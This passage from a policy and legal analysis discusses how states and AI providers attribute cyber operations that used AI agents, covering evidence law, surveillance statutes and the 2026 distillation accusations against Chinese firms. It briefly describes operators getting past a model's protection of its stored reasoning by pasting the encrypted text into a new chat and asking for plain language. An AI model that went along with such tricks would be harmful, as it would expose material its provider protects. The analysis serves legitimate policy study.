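The ICJ has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, as in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, a standard close to the last row of the table. Stopping a port's cranes is far less grave than genocide, so a court might accept weaker evidence. Nobody knows how much weaker, because no international court has yet decided a dispute between states over a cyber operation. Accused states are unlikely to consent to a court's jurisdiction, and their accusers may not want to reveal intelligence.

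The confidence levels that intelligence agencies use don't correspond to these standards. An agency may have high confidence in a judgement that rests on evidence no court will see. Probabilities are also hard to translate into legal standards, because courts rarely put numbers on proof. But a claim with a 73 per cent chance of being true, as in the earlier Russian example, would be more likely true than not but far from fully conclusive.

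The state that makes a claim normally has to prove it. Some writers argue that a state whose computers launched a cyber attack should have to show that it was not responsible, because it has better access to the evidence. Chen and colleagues, who include two lawyers from Chinese universities and two from European ones, agree that current law does not support reversing the burden in this way. The African Union also placed the burden on the accuser in 2024, according to CCDCOE's *State responsibility*.

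A claimant can still rely on inference. In 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. Because a victim may be unable to get direct proof from territory another state controls, the ICJ in its 1949 judgment allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so the court inferred that it must have known about the mines. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, without finding that it had laid the mines.

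A court might use provider records in the same way, combining the time of an operator's instruction with the port's logs and an official's messages to infer that the state had ordered the attack. But the ICJ gave Britain more freedom to rely on inference partly because Albania controlled the evidence. If a provider in a third country holds the best evidence, the claimant may have to explain why it didn't try to get it.

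After the explosions, Britain also swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. The court ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still used the evidence from it. Governments that hack into an adversary's network to identify an intruder face a similar problem. The Chinese lawyers would generally reject unlawfully obtained evidence as a basis for public attribution or retaliation. The European lawyers would let a state rely on it if the attribution was correct, while holding that state responsible for how it got the evidence.

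### The cost of retaliating against the wrong state

A countermeasure is a step that would normally break international law, but that an injured state may take to make the responsible state stop its unlawful conduct and repair the harm. For example, the injured state might freeze the other state's assets or disable the servers behind an attack. A countermeasure must be proportionate and cannot involve force. Eichensehr notes in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that the law permits countermeasures only against the responsible state, which implies that the injured state must identify it first.

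Suppose the government whose port was attacked disables servers in a neighbouring country because it believes that country's intelligence service stopped the cranes. The government later learns that criminals from elsewhere had rented the servers. Disabling them was unlawful, even though the mistake was honest. A mistaken accusation without countermeasures may damage a government's reputation, but it is not necessarily unlawful.

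The two pairs of lawyers disagree about what a government must know before it acts. The European pair finds no set standard outside the courts, so the risk of being wrong is the main legal restraint. The Chinese pair thinks the evidence should reach some minimum level first, although nobody has defined it. A government that retaliated on thin evidence and turned out to be right would clearly be at fault only under the Chinese approach. Published national positions don't settle the disagreement. The Czech Republic asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty" and Estonia for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of attribution doesn't justify lowering the standard.

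Many scholars favour a sliding scale, on which a more severe response needs stronger evidence. This seems sensible for attacks by AI agents, because a government may be under pressure to respond within hours, long before a provider has found the right account. In the meantime, the government can ask the provider to suspend a suspected account, which requires no finding about a state. It can also expel diplomats or take other unfriendly but lawful steps. A plea of necessity may excuse action against an attack even if the government has not identified a responsible state, but only if there is no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

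### Whether an accuser has to show its evidence

A UN group of government experts wrote in 2015 that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". A second group repeated this in 2021 and added that holding a state responsible involves complex technical, legal and political considerations. Both reports also cautioned that the fact that an attack appears to come from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The word "should" expresses an expectation, and neither report requires an accuser to publish its evidence.

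The United States and Britain have explicitly denied that international law obliges a state to reveal its evidence before responding to a cyber operation. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, took this position in 2016, and Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, did the same in 2018. Chen and colleagues find no published national position that treats disclosure as a legal duty. Russia comes closest, saying that states should refrain from public accusations without the necessary technical evidence.

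Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argues that states should create a duty for governments that publicly accuse another state to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. The duty is meant to prevent baseless and false accusations. Eichensehr criticises the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for blocking the development of standards of evidence.

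The main objection to requiring disclosure is that it can deprive a government of the intelligence source it needs to detect the next attack. A strict duty might therefore lead governments to keep quiet about attacks they could correctly attribute. But Eichensehr's standard doesn't require them to publish everything, and if they had to disclose nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether an accusation was well founded or merely convenient.

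Provider records could make it easier for a government to publish evidence while protecting its secret sources. A government that had identified an operator from an intercepted call could keep the call secret and publish the times of the AI agent's actions, some file names and the addresses it used. The victim and other companies could then check these against their own logs. This would corroborate the intrusion and perhaps the account, but not that a state ordered the operation, since evidence of the order might appear only in the secret material. Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002 would have failed Eichensehr's test if a government had issued it, because it contained neither technical indicators nor reasons for blaming China.

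### The state where the provider runs its models

A state can also be responsible for failing to act against someone else's operation. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. A state that makes reasonable efforts to stop an operation has not breached this duty, even if those efforts fail.

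Governments disagree about whether this is a binding rule in cyberspace. The UN experts of 2015 listed it as a voluntary norm. Digital Watch reports that 32 countries and two regional groups had published legal positions by 2025. Chatham House finds that most states with published positions consider the duty binding, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not accept it as customary law, and neither do Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand.

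If the duty is binding, it could plausibly apply to a state that hosts a provider. The European lawyers in Chen's group think it requires a state to stop an ongoing wrongful operation that starts in or passes through its infrastructure. An agent's requests pass through the provider's data centre hundreds of times, and the operation may stop if the provider closes the account. However, the commands usually reach the victim from the operator's own machine or a rented server, perhaps in a third country, and the provider's data centre and headquarters may be in different countries. No court has decided whether running the model is enough of a connection for the duty to apply. Gupta also points out that the older rule against cross-border harm mostly concerns physical consequences, which would exclude many data thefts.

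Knowledge would be the next difficulty, because states have not agreed whether a government must actually know about an operation or whether it is enough that it should have known. A private provider's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. In the intrusions into Mexican agencies that involved Claude and GPT-4.1, for instance, Mexico would have had to show that American officials knew or should have known about the intrusions while they were happening and failed to take reasonable steps. The United States could answer that it accepts no such duty and that both companies banned the operator's accounts.

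The case against a host state becomes stronger once the victim has given that state an account identifier or a precise time and target. If the host then does nothing while the agent continues, it can hardly claim that it did not know. A law requiring providers to report intrusions to their government would also inform that government earlier, and so might expose it to more claims. France and Switzerland have said that a breach of due diligence can justify countermeasures, so a host state could face them over an attack it did not order or want.

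The argument is much weaker against a state whose companies publish open-weight models. If someone runs such a model abroad, the state may have no way to learn about the attack and no account to close.

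## How provider records reach governments and courts

A government must obtain a provider's record before it can use it to protest, retaliate or prosecute. Suppose an American provider has found the account behind the theft of the shipping company's contracts. The provider can voluntarily give some of the record to US agencies, and the agencies can compel it to hand over more. The rules differ for account details, technical traces and conversations, and Congress wrote all the main ones before anyone used an AI agent to carry out an intrusion.

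### What a provider may volunteer

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that carry or store communications for the public. With some exceptions, they may not disclose the contents of those communications to anyone or give account records to US authorities. One exception, for emergencies, applies when a provider believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury. An attack on a hospital would probably qualify, but the theft of contracts would not.

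Another exception lets a provider disclose records to protect its own rights or property. It suits cases where a customer pays with stolen cards or tries to copy the model, but it suits an intrusion into somebody else's network less well, because most of the harm falls on the victim rather than the provider. If the intruder used a stolen API key, the rightful account holder may be able to consent to disclosure, which is simpler than relying on this exception.

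Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the Act covers AI conversations. It protects services that let users send or receive communications, which is an awkward description of a chatbot. It also protects services that store or process data for the public, including material a computer creates from what the customer sent, and a model's reply fits that wording well. But this second protection applies only if the provider may not access the contents for other purposes. A company that trains new models on its customers' chats may therefore fall outside it, while one that only checks business traffic for abuse has a better claim to be covered. If the Act doesn't apply, the provider is freer to disclose conversations, limited mainly by its contracts and privacy law.

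### What agencies can compel

| Route | What it can deliver | Main condition | Does it cover AI conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Name, connection times, network addresses, payment source | Relevance to an investigation | Clear for account details |
| Court order | Other records without content, such as usage logs | Specific facts showing relevance | Clear for usage records |
| Search warrant | Prompts, outputs and files | Probable cause, in a judge's view | Clear, even if the 1986 Act doesn't apply |
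| Section 702 | Communications of foreigners abroad | A foreign intelligence purpose and yearly court approval | Probable, but not publicly confirmed |

A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches, requires the government to get a warrant for the contents of emails. The same reasoning fits private AI conversations, though foreigners abroad generally have no Fourth Amendment rights. Under the 1986 Act, an agency can also require a covered provider to preserve records for 90 days while it prepares its application, and for another 90 if it renews the request. Without such a request, the provider may delete the conversation before the application is ready.

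The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data became public in October 2025 and concerned child abuse material rather than hacking. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that an undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several dark web sites, who described using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and replies. The agent's department cited those texts in asking OpenAI for the account behind them, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

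Pfefferkorn reports that the warrant sought names, addresses and payment data, but according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the department did not ask for identifying information, because agents had already identified the suspect from remarks about, among other things, working for a military base.

The search resembled one for an exact-text canary because the replies were long and specific. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously. The shipping company would rarely know its intruder's prompts, but it could give the name of a stolen file. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the file name was specific enough.

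### Surveillance of foreigners abroad

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US intelligence agencies can require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners they believe to be abroad. The agencies don't need a warrant for each person, but a special court approves the scope of collection once a year. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners annually.

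A 2024 amendment extended the law to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This group very probably includes AI providers. Orders under the law are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any AI provider has received one.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Companies still have to comply. Some lawmakers worry that a company will use the lapse to challenge an order, though McDaniel found that advocates on all sides expect such a challenge to fail.

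An agency that learned an operator's email address from an AI account could use Section 702 surveillance to look for a message from an official assigning the target, which is evidence for attribution that a provider's records usually lack. The surveillance is less useful to prosecutors, who must notify a defendant if they rely on Section 702 material and may then have to defend the surveillance in court. An intelligence service that wants to protect the source may prefer to keep the case out of court.

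### A threat-sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, distinct from the US cybersecurity agency CISA) allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with the government and each other for a cybersecurity purpose, even where another law would forbid it. Indicators include hostile server addresses, methods of attack and descriptions of stolen data. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

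The provider in the shipping case could clearly share the address of the intruder's server and the flaw the agent exploited, and probably also commands that show the method. But a request for help with coursework would be hard to present as an indicator, even though it might identify the operator. The law therefore works better for evidence that other security companies already collect than for evidence distinctive to an AI provider's records.

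According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, companies that follow the Act's rules receive protections covering liability, public disclosure, legal privilege and use by regulators. These protections first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed them for short periods, and the renewal that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 was retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

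The protections now run only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want them to last until 2035. Senator Rand Paul has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend them briefly again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). During a lapse, companies can still share many indicators, but their lawyers have to consider the 1986 Act and the risk of lawsuits each time.

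### What Anthropic and Google told Congress

On 17 December 2025, two House subcommittees questioned both companies about AI and cyber attacks. In the hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Logan Graham of Anthropic says the company detected the GTG-1002 campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, when an automated system triggered a human investigation. He attributes the delay to the operators dividing up their tasks, using a cover story, and hiding their connections behind a private network.

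As it banned accounts and warned targets, Anthropic "coordinated with authorities to gather actionable intelligence". Graham did not identify the authorities or explain what they received. Anthropic also shared technical indicators with partners, including other leading AI companies.

Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see when somebody misused an AI tool. Graham did not know. Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the department worked with Anthropic, and Graham could not name one but offered to follow up. He leads a team that tests models, so his answers don't prove that Anthropic had no contact with the department. But he asked Congress to set up formal channels like those for critical infrastructure, which suggests that the existing arrangements were inadequate.

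Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security, supported renewing CISA 2015 and wanted more sharing through the centres that pool threat information within an industry, such as health care or energy. He described malware that uses an AI model to rewrite or disguise its code during an attack, but he did not describe a procedure for telling an agency that a foreign state had misused Google's own models.

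Graham's written statement added a little to the public evidence against China. Graham wrote that the operators took lunch breaks that fitted the Chinese working day, and that some technical evidence came from the network they used to hide. The lunch breaks are part of the same timing evidence as the office hours and the holiday. The network could be much better evidence, but Graham did not describe what linked it to China.

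None of the representatives asked for that link. Seth Magaziner called the campaign a Chinese government attack on "our country", while Graham's statement described the targets as systems of "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may be American, but the description had lost precision by the time Congress discussed it.

### Requests from other countries

Mexican police who wanted the conversations behind the thefts from Mexican agencies could request them under Mexico's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. The request would go to the US Justice Department, and American prosecutors would ask a judge for a warrant. The Mexican evidence would have to meet the US standard of probable cause. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average, so the police would need to have the conversations preserved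 at the start.

Foreign governments can get account details faster than contents, because the 1986 Act's restriction on volunteering account records covers only disclosures to American government bodies. An American provider can therefore give an account's name and network addresses, but not its contents, to the Mexican police more freely than to the FBI.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires covered US providers to produce data they control, wherever they store it. It also allows the United States to make agreements that let foreign authorities investigating serious crimes send orders directly to American companies. The first two agreements were with Britain and Australia. The British agreement covers companies that process computer data for the public, a definition that fits AI providers more clearly than those in the 1986 Act. British investigators can't use the agreement to target Americans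 or anyone in the United States.

European data protection law permits disclosure within limits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company can have a legitimate interest in preventing attacks or reporting a crime, but it should share no more personal data than necessary. That limit is hard to meet when a conversation contains thousands of people's stolen records. A US court order does not by itself justify sending data out of the European Union; the company needs a treaty or another legal ground.

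From 18 August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence let authorities in one member state order a company that serves European customers to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover companies that process data for users only if storage is a defining part of the service. They might therefore cover a chatbot that keeps a user's history but not a service that deletes prompts after 30 days. An American provider could receive a European order for content that US law bars it from disclosing.

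### Whether a provider has to report a foreign state

Under both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, a provider's duty to report misuse depends mainly on how much harm occurred. Neither law requires a report simply because a foreign state was responsible.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A cyber attack can qualify if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the attack caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. GTG-1002 would almost certainly not have qualified, because Anthropic reported no harm on that scale and people approved the important steps. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a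 72-hour deadline for similar incidents.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent stopped a port's cranes for two days, the disruption might not count as irreversible. Espionage is even harder to classify, though a large theft of personal data might count as a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

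Other reporting laws mostly require the victim to report. A 2022 US law, for example, directs critical infrastructure operators to report attacks on their own systems. A provider could therefore watch a foreign intelligence service steal a ministry's email and have no duty to tell anyone, at least under the California law.

### What a criminal court needs

An American indictment requires only probable cause, and a grand jury can rely on second-hand evidence. Foreign intelligence officers rarely come to trial, so a court may never test the provider's record in a case against them. If the person who stole from the shipping company stood trial, prosecutors would need to support each part of the record separately.

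| Part of the record | How prosecutors could use it | What they would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Call times, account and network addresses | As routine business records or computer data | Who was using the account |
| The instruction to steal the contracts | As the defendant's own statement | That the defendant wrote it |
| A tool result showing a successful login | As computer output | That it came unaltered from the company's server |
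| The agent's report of what it stole | As a lead to check | That the report is accurate |

Prosecutors first have to authenticate the record, which means giving the jury enough evidence to find that it is what they claim. A provider's employee can certify how the system stores calls. Investigators can compute a hash of the file when the provider exports it and again before trial, to show that nobody changed the copy. This matters for files like the spreadsheet OpenAI supplied, which anyone can edit. Investigators should also keep a chain of custody, a list of everyone who held the evidence and when. In US courts, a gap in that list usually makes the evidence less persuasive but doesn't exclude it.

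Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, but the business-records exception lets prosecutors use records that a company makes routinely at the time of an event. The exception works well for a log of calls, but it doesn't establish who wrote a message. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Facebook could vouch only that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. Prosecutors needed other evidence that the defendant was the author, and they had enough, including witnesses' testimony and personal details in the chats.

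A provider's investigation report is different from its logs. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that prosecutors cannot submit a forensic analyst's certificate without giving the defendant a chance to cross-examine the analyst. An investigator who concluded that an account was used to rob the shipping company would probably have to explain the method in public. If a model did much of the analysis, as Claude did for GTG-1002, a person would need to be able to defend each finding.

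Proving that a named person used the account is likely to be the hardest part, because keys can be stolen, access can be resold and logins can be shared. The best evidence would be a laptop seized from the suspect that held the same conversations as the provider's record. An API key found on the laptop would be weaker evidence, since the suspect could have bought it from someone who stole it.

### Chat records in a Sydney court

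An Australian case shows how prosecutors may use AI conversations when the defendant's conduct is largely undisputed. According to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026), Christopher Duff has pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data, involving almost 9,000 documents from a New South Wales courts website. Prosecutors allege he had ChatGPT write scripts to download the documents in bulk, then asked it for "coaching" on what to say to the police.

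Duff's lawyer told the court that there might be no dispute that Duff was responsible for some of the conduct, but suggested that prosecutors had to prove he knew he lacked authorisation, not merely that he was reckless. His chats with ChatGPT could matter a great deal on this point, because he had asked whether what was done was unauthorised, or a crime. Prosecutors might argue that the question shows he knew, but it could equally show that he was unsure. It would be much worse for him if he asked before the downloads than afterwards.

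Information Age does not report whether the conversations came from OpenAI or from the two laptops police seized. If they came from the laptops, OpenAI's copy could confirm that nobody had altered them. The court adjourned the case in September 2026. Police prosecutors told the judge that Australian courts had not yet considered AI conversations as evidence of motive.

They also pointed to a New York case. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal court ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude. Suspects who use a chatbot for legal help may therefore be creating evidence that prosecutors can use. Neither case tests whether a provider's records can connect a hacker to a government.

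### Faster sharing and the risk of surveillance

An intruder can take over a company's cloud systems within hours, so a warning delayed until a warrant is issued may come too late to prevent serious harm. Graham told Congress that sharing "should always happen faster and more".

Providers risk becoming a permanent source of surveillance. People discuss illnesses, legal troubles and politics with chatbots, and tools that search for spies could also search for those conversations. Pfefferkorn especially worries about reverse warrants, which require a company to identify the people connected with a given text or place. Google received so many for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history. The ChatGPT warrant sought one user, but a later one could seek everyone who had asked about a protest or an abortion. A search for meaning-based canaries would have a similar problem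 because it would produce many false matches.

Foreign intelligence collection can also pick up data about people who never used the model. If a foreign thief pasted an American hospital's patient files into a conversation, an agency that collected the conversation would get the files too. Advocacy groups want Congress to require a warrant before officials search Section 702 material for Americans' data, and stolen records in AI conversations strengthen their case.

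Keeping providers independent can also help keep their records admissible in court. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches its own records for its own purposes. If officials direct the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence. A law that forced providers to scan every conversation for foreign spies could therefore damage prosecutions of people in the United States. It might also push careful users, including spies, towards open-weight models that no provider can search.

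Most of the information that must be shared within hours is technical. A provider can warn the victim and share server addresses without revealing the whole conversation. Identifying the operator usually takes longer, so investigators lose little by waiting for a warrant, as long as someone preserves the record on the first day. Waiting would work badly if the conversation itself contained the urgent fact, such as the date an operator planned to stop a port's cranes. The emergency exception covers danger to people but not to infrastructure. Congress could extend it to imminent, serious damage to essential services, which would be a much smaller change than giving agencies general access to AI conversations.

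## Public accusations by companies and by governments

Foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial, so often the most a government can do with the evidence against them is publish an accusation. But the intruders then learn that they were being watched and may abandon servers that investigators were still monitoring, and the accused state may retaliate. A government could instead complain in private, or say nothing and keep watching.

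### Why name anyone

A government that publicly accuses another shows other states what conduct it considers unacceptable, and makes sanctions or a joint protest easier to justify. The accusation can also prompt defenders to act. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency had named Russian military intelligence as exploiting a particular software flaw because administrators fix a flaw sooner when they know spies are using it. A successful case also helps an agency defend its budget. Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, distinguishes short-, medium- and long-term functions, so an accusation that changes nothing at first may still serve a purpose.

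There is only poor evidence that public exposure deters intruders, though governments often hope it will. Researchers at Columbia University studied nine hacking groups after public disclosures and concluded that the disclosures had failed to deter similar operations. The groups did pause, presumably to replace what they had lost. AI agents could shorten those pauses, since the Russian group GTG-20006 used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

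The Netherlands made an unusually well-prepared accusation against Russia in 2018. On 13 April, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch waited until 4 October to announce this, then published the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to a Moscow airport. Because the evidence came from an arrest, publishing it exposed hardly any secret sources. The delay gave diplomats time to recruit support, and within a day seventeen other states and two international organisations had backed the accusation in some form.

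Few governments publicly attribute cyber operations as often as the United States. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a comparison of four countries by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, counts 164 official attributions, 109 of them by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. It finds no clear agreement among states on how to make such attributions responsibly.

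### From Mandiant to the AI companies

In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant published a report that set the pattern for naming a government, although companies had published research on state hackers before. Mandiant traced a group it called APT1, which had stolen data from at least 141 organisations, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army in Shanghai. It also released more than 3,000 indicators of the group's activity so that others could search their own networks for them. China denied the accusation. In May 2014, US prosecutors indicted five officers of the same unit and identified one of them as "UglyGorilla", a handle in Mandiant's report.

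This arrangement suited both sides. The US government could keep its own intelligence secret while a company made the case, then decide when to endorse it. Mandiant got a lot of publicity, and another security company, FireEye, bought it for about a billion dollars within a year. But a government can't count on companies to wait for a convenient moment. A company may publish while diplomats are negotiating, or expose an intruder whom an intelligence service was quietly observing.

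| | Government | Security company | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Intercepts, informants, legal orders, material from companies | Malware and logs from customers' networks | Instructions, outputs and account details for its own models |
| Speed | Slower if allies or prosecutors take part | Can publish as soon as it is satisfied | About two months from detection to publication for GTG-1002 |
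| Who can check the claim | Courts and legislators, if they get access | Rivals that see the same malware | Usually only people the provider lets in |
| Power to punish | Sanctions, indictments, expulsions | Publicity and blocking | Bans, lawsuits over its terms of use |
| Possible ulterior motive | Diplomacy, budgets | Selling protection | Advertising its models, hindering rivals, influencing regulation |

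Governments are less accountable in practice than they are formally, because legislators seldom see the intelligence and most cases never reach a court. According to a summary by Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, Egloff observes in an article that accusations by both states and security companies are often neither transparent nor verifiable. Governments also choose whom to accuse publicly. Allies regularly spy on one another and usually settle the matter in private.

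### What sets an AI provider apart

Mandiant examined other people's malware on its customers' networks. When Anthropic or OpenAI accuses somebody of misuse, the operation relied partly on the company's own product. Publishing the accusation can embarrass the company, because the model's safeguards failed at least for a while. It can also be good advertising, because it presents the model as powerful and the company as vigilant. Outsiders can't tell which consideration influenced the publication more.

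Mandiant's competitors could look for the same files on their own customers' computers, but no competitor can look up an Anthropic account. Other AI providers may have records of the same operator that would help corroborate an accusation, but they often share the accuser's interests.

Those interests are strongest when the accused is a competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused Chinese companies of copying its models and asked industry and policymakers for "rapid, coordinated action". Action against Chinese AI companies could help Anthropic sell Claude. That is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't make the accusation false, since a company whose work really was being copied by a competitor would also ask for action.

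Claims from a provider's records can also seem better supported as other people repeat them. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, AI policy researcher Toner (2026) supported some claims with a letter from OpenAI to a congressional committee, a Google threat report and Anthropic's February post. These were reasonable sources, since hardly anyone else has the data. But when the same accusation appears in a company's blog, congressional testimony and a newspaper, all three may be based on one set of logs.

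### The distillation dispute

The 2026 accusations about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, concern copying models rather than breaking into networks. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The accusers say the Chinese developers used false accounts and intermediaries to collect outputs from American models in bulk, against the providers' terms, and trained competing models on those outputs.

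OpenAI made its accusation on 12 February and Anthropic made its own later that month, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the Chinese company Moonshot AI and reported that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, according to Bouchard, who writes about AI. Anthropic has since attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

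The match with staff profiles is better evidence than a count of exchanges. It connects accounts to people whose employer is public, so linking those people to an organisation is much easier than it was for the Hunan students or "JackPoterz". It would still matter whether those accounts did the bulk copying, because engineers at Moonshot may also use Claude for ordinary programming.

OpenAI published less about its own case against Moonshot. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a common pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The 4,000 users averaged only four prompts each, which would look harmless in any single account, so the evidence of a campaign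 was the similarity between accounts.

The operators wanted the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which OpenAI stores in encrypted form. They copied the encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain language. OpenAI says they did not break the encryption or access a database.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and was unsure whether the rest was connected. Its post gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution, as Johnson points out, and the company declined to add anything "for security reasons". Outside researchers had reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which makes the description of the method more credible but is not evidence of who used it.

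Even a correct attribution would leave it unclear what law the copying broke. LawAI, a research institute, argues that US trade secret law does not seem to cover mass distillation, because the copiers receive the kind of output any legitimate customer could get. It says its conclusion would be different if the copiers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, but it finds no evidence that they can. OpenAI's account of the July campaign, if it is accurate, could be such evidence.

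### What the September advisory rests on

The US government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". For several of these companies, it lists the American models they copied, the skills they wanted and the Chinese models they trained.

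The agencies present these findings without explaining how they reached them. Their only footnote in the description of DeepSeek's campaign cites DeepSeek's own technical report, which they use to dispute the company's stated training costs. Much of the detail is the kind that a provider's records would contain, such as the content of the requests and which model received them.

Some of the U.S. agencies' advisory closely resembles what Anthropic had already published. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory's claim that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, which Anthropic had reported in February. SecureWorld also notes that the advisory points to industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies therefore relied on provider data for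 at least part of their case, so their agreement with Anthropic on those points is not independent confirmation.

Other claims would be hard to establish from a provider's records alone. A log can show that Moonshot received answers from Claude Fable 5, but not that it then trained Kimi K3 on them. The agencies may have learned this from an informant or an intercepted message, or inferred it from the timing and subjects of the requests. If they have secret evidence, the advisory is much stronger than the companies' posts, but readers can't tell how much of the advisory is based on such evidence.

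The advisory also contains an error that anyone can check. It says DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. DeepSeek updated its models after their first release, but this doesn't explain how it could have copied models before they came out. The agencies may have got the end date wrong.

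The list for Moonshot has another oddity. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have used legally without OpenAI having any record. Neither problem makes the main accusation unlikely, but they suggest that somebody assembled the lists from several sources without checking each entry closely.

NSA, CISA and FBI go further and infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development. The scale shows how much the companies collected but not how much they gained from it. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls quantity a crude measure because adding another model's outputs to the training data sometimes makes the new model worse. Just Security, a law and policy journal, also considers the gain hard to measure from outside.

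### Awareness without direction

"Likely with Chinese government awareness" is a much weaker claim than "state-sponsored". SecureWorld finds no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and describes the government's awareness as an inference. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' position is that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

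The claim's significance also depends on when officials became aware of the alleged copying. After February 2026, they could have learned of it from the news, because OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly accused the companies. Awareness in late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began, would be more significant, but the advisory gives no date. Even early knowledge would fall far short of the instructions, direction or control that make a private company's conduct the state's own.

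Unlike the usual accusation against Chinese hackers, the distillation advisory was also issued only by American agencies. In August 2025, when CISA and other agencies described Chinese state-sponsored intrusions into networks around the world, international partners signed with them. Allies may have been less interested in the distillation advisory because the injured companies are American, so their absence doesn't show that they doubted the evidence.

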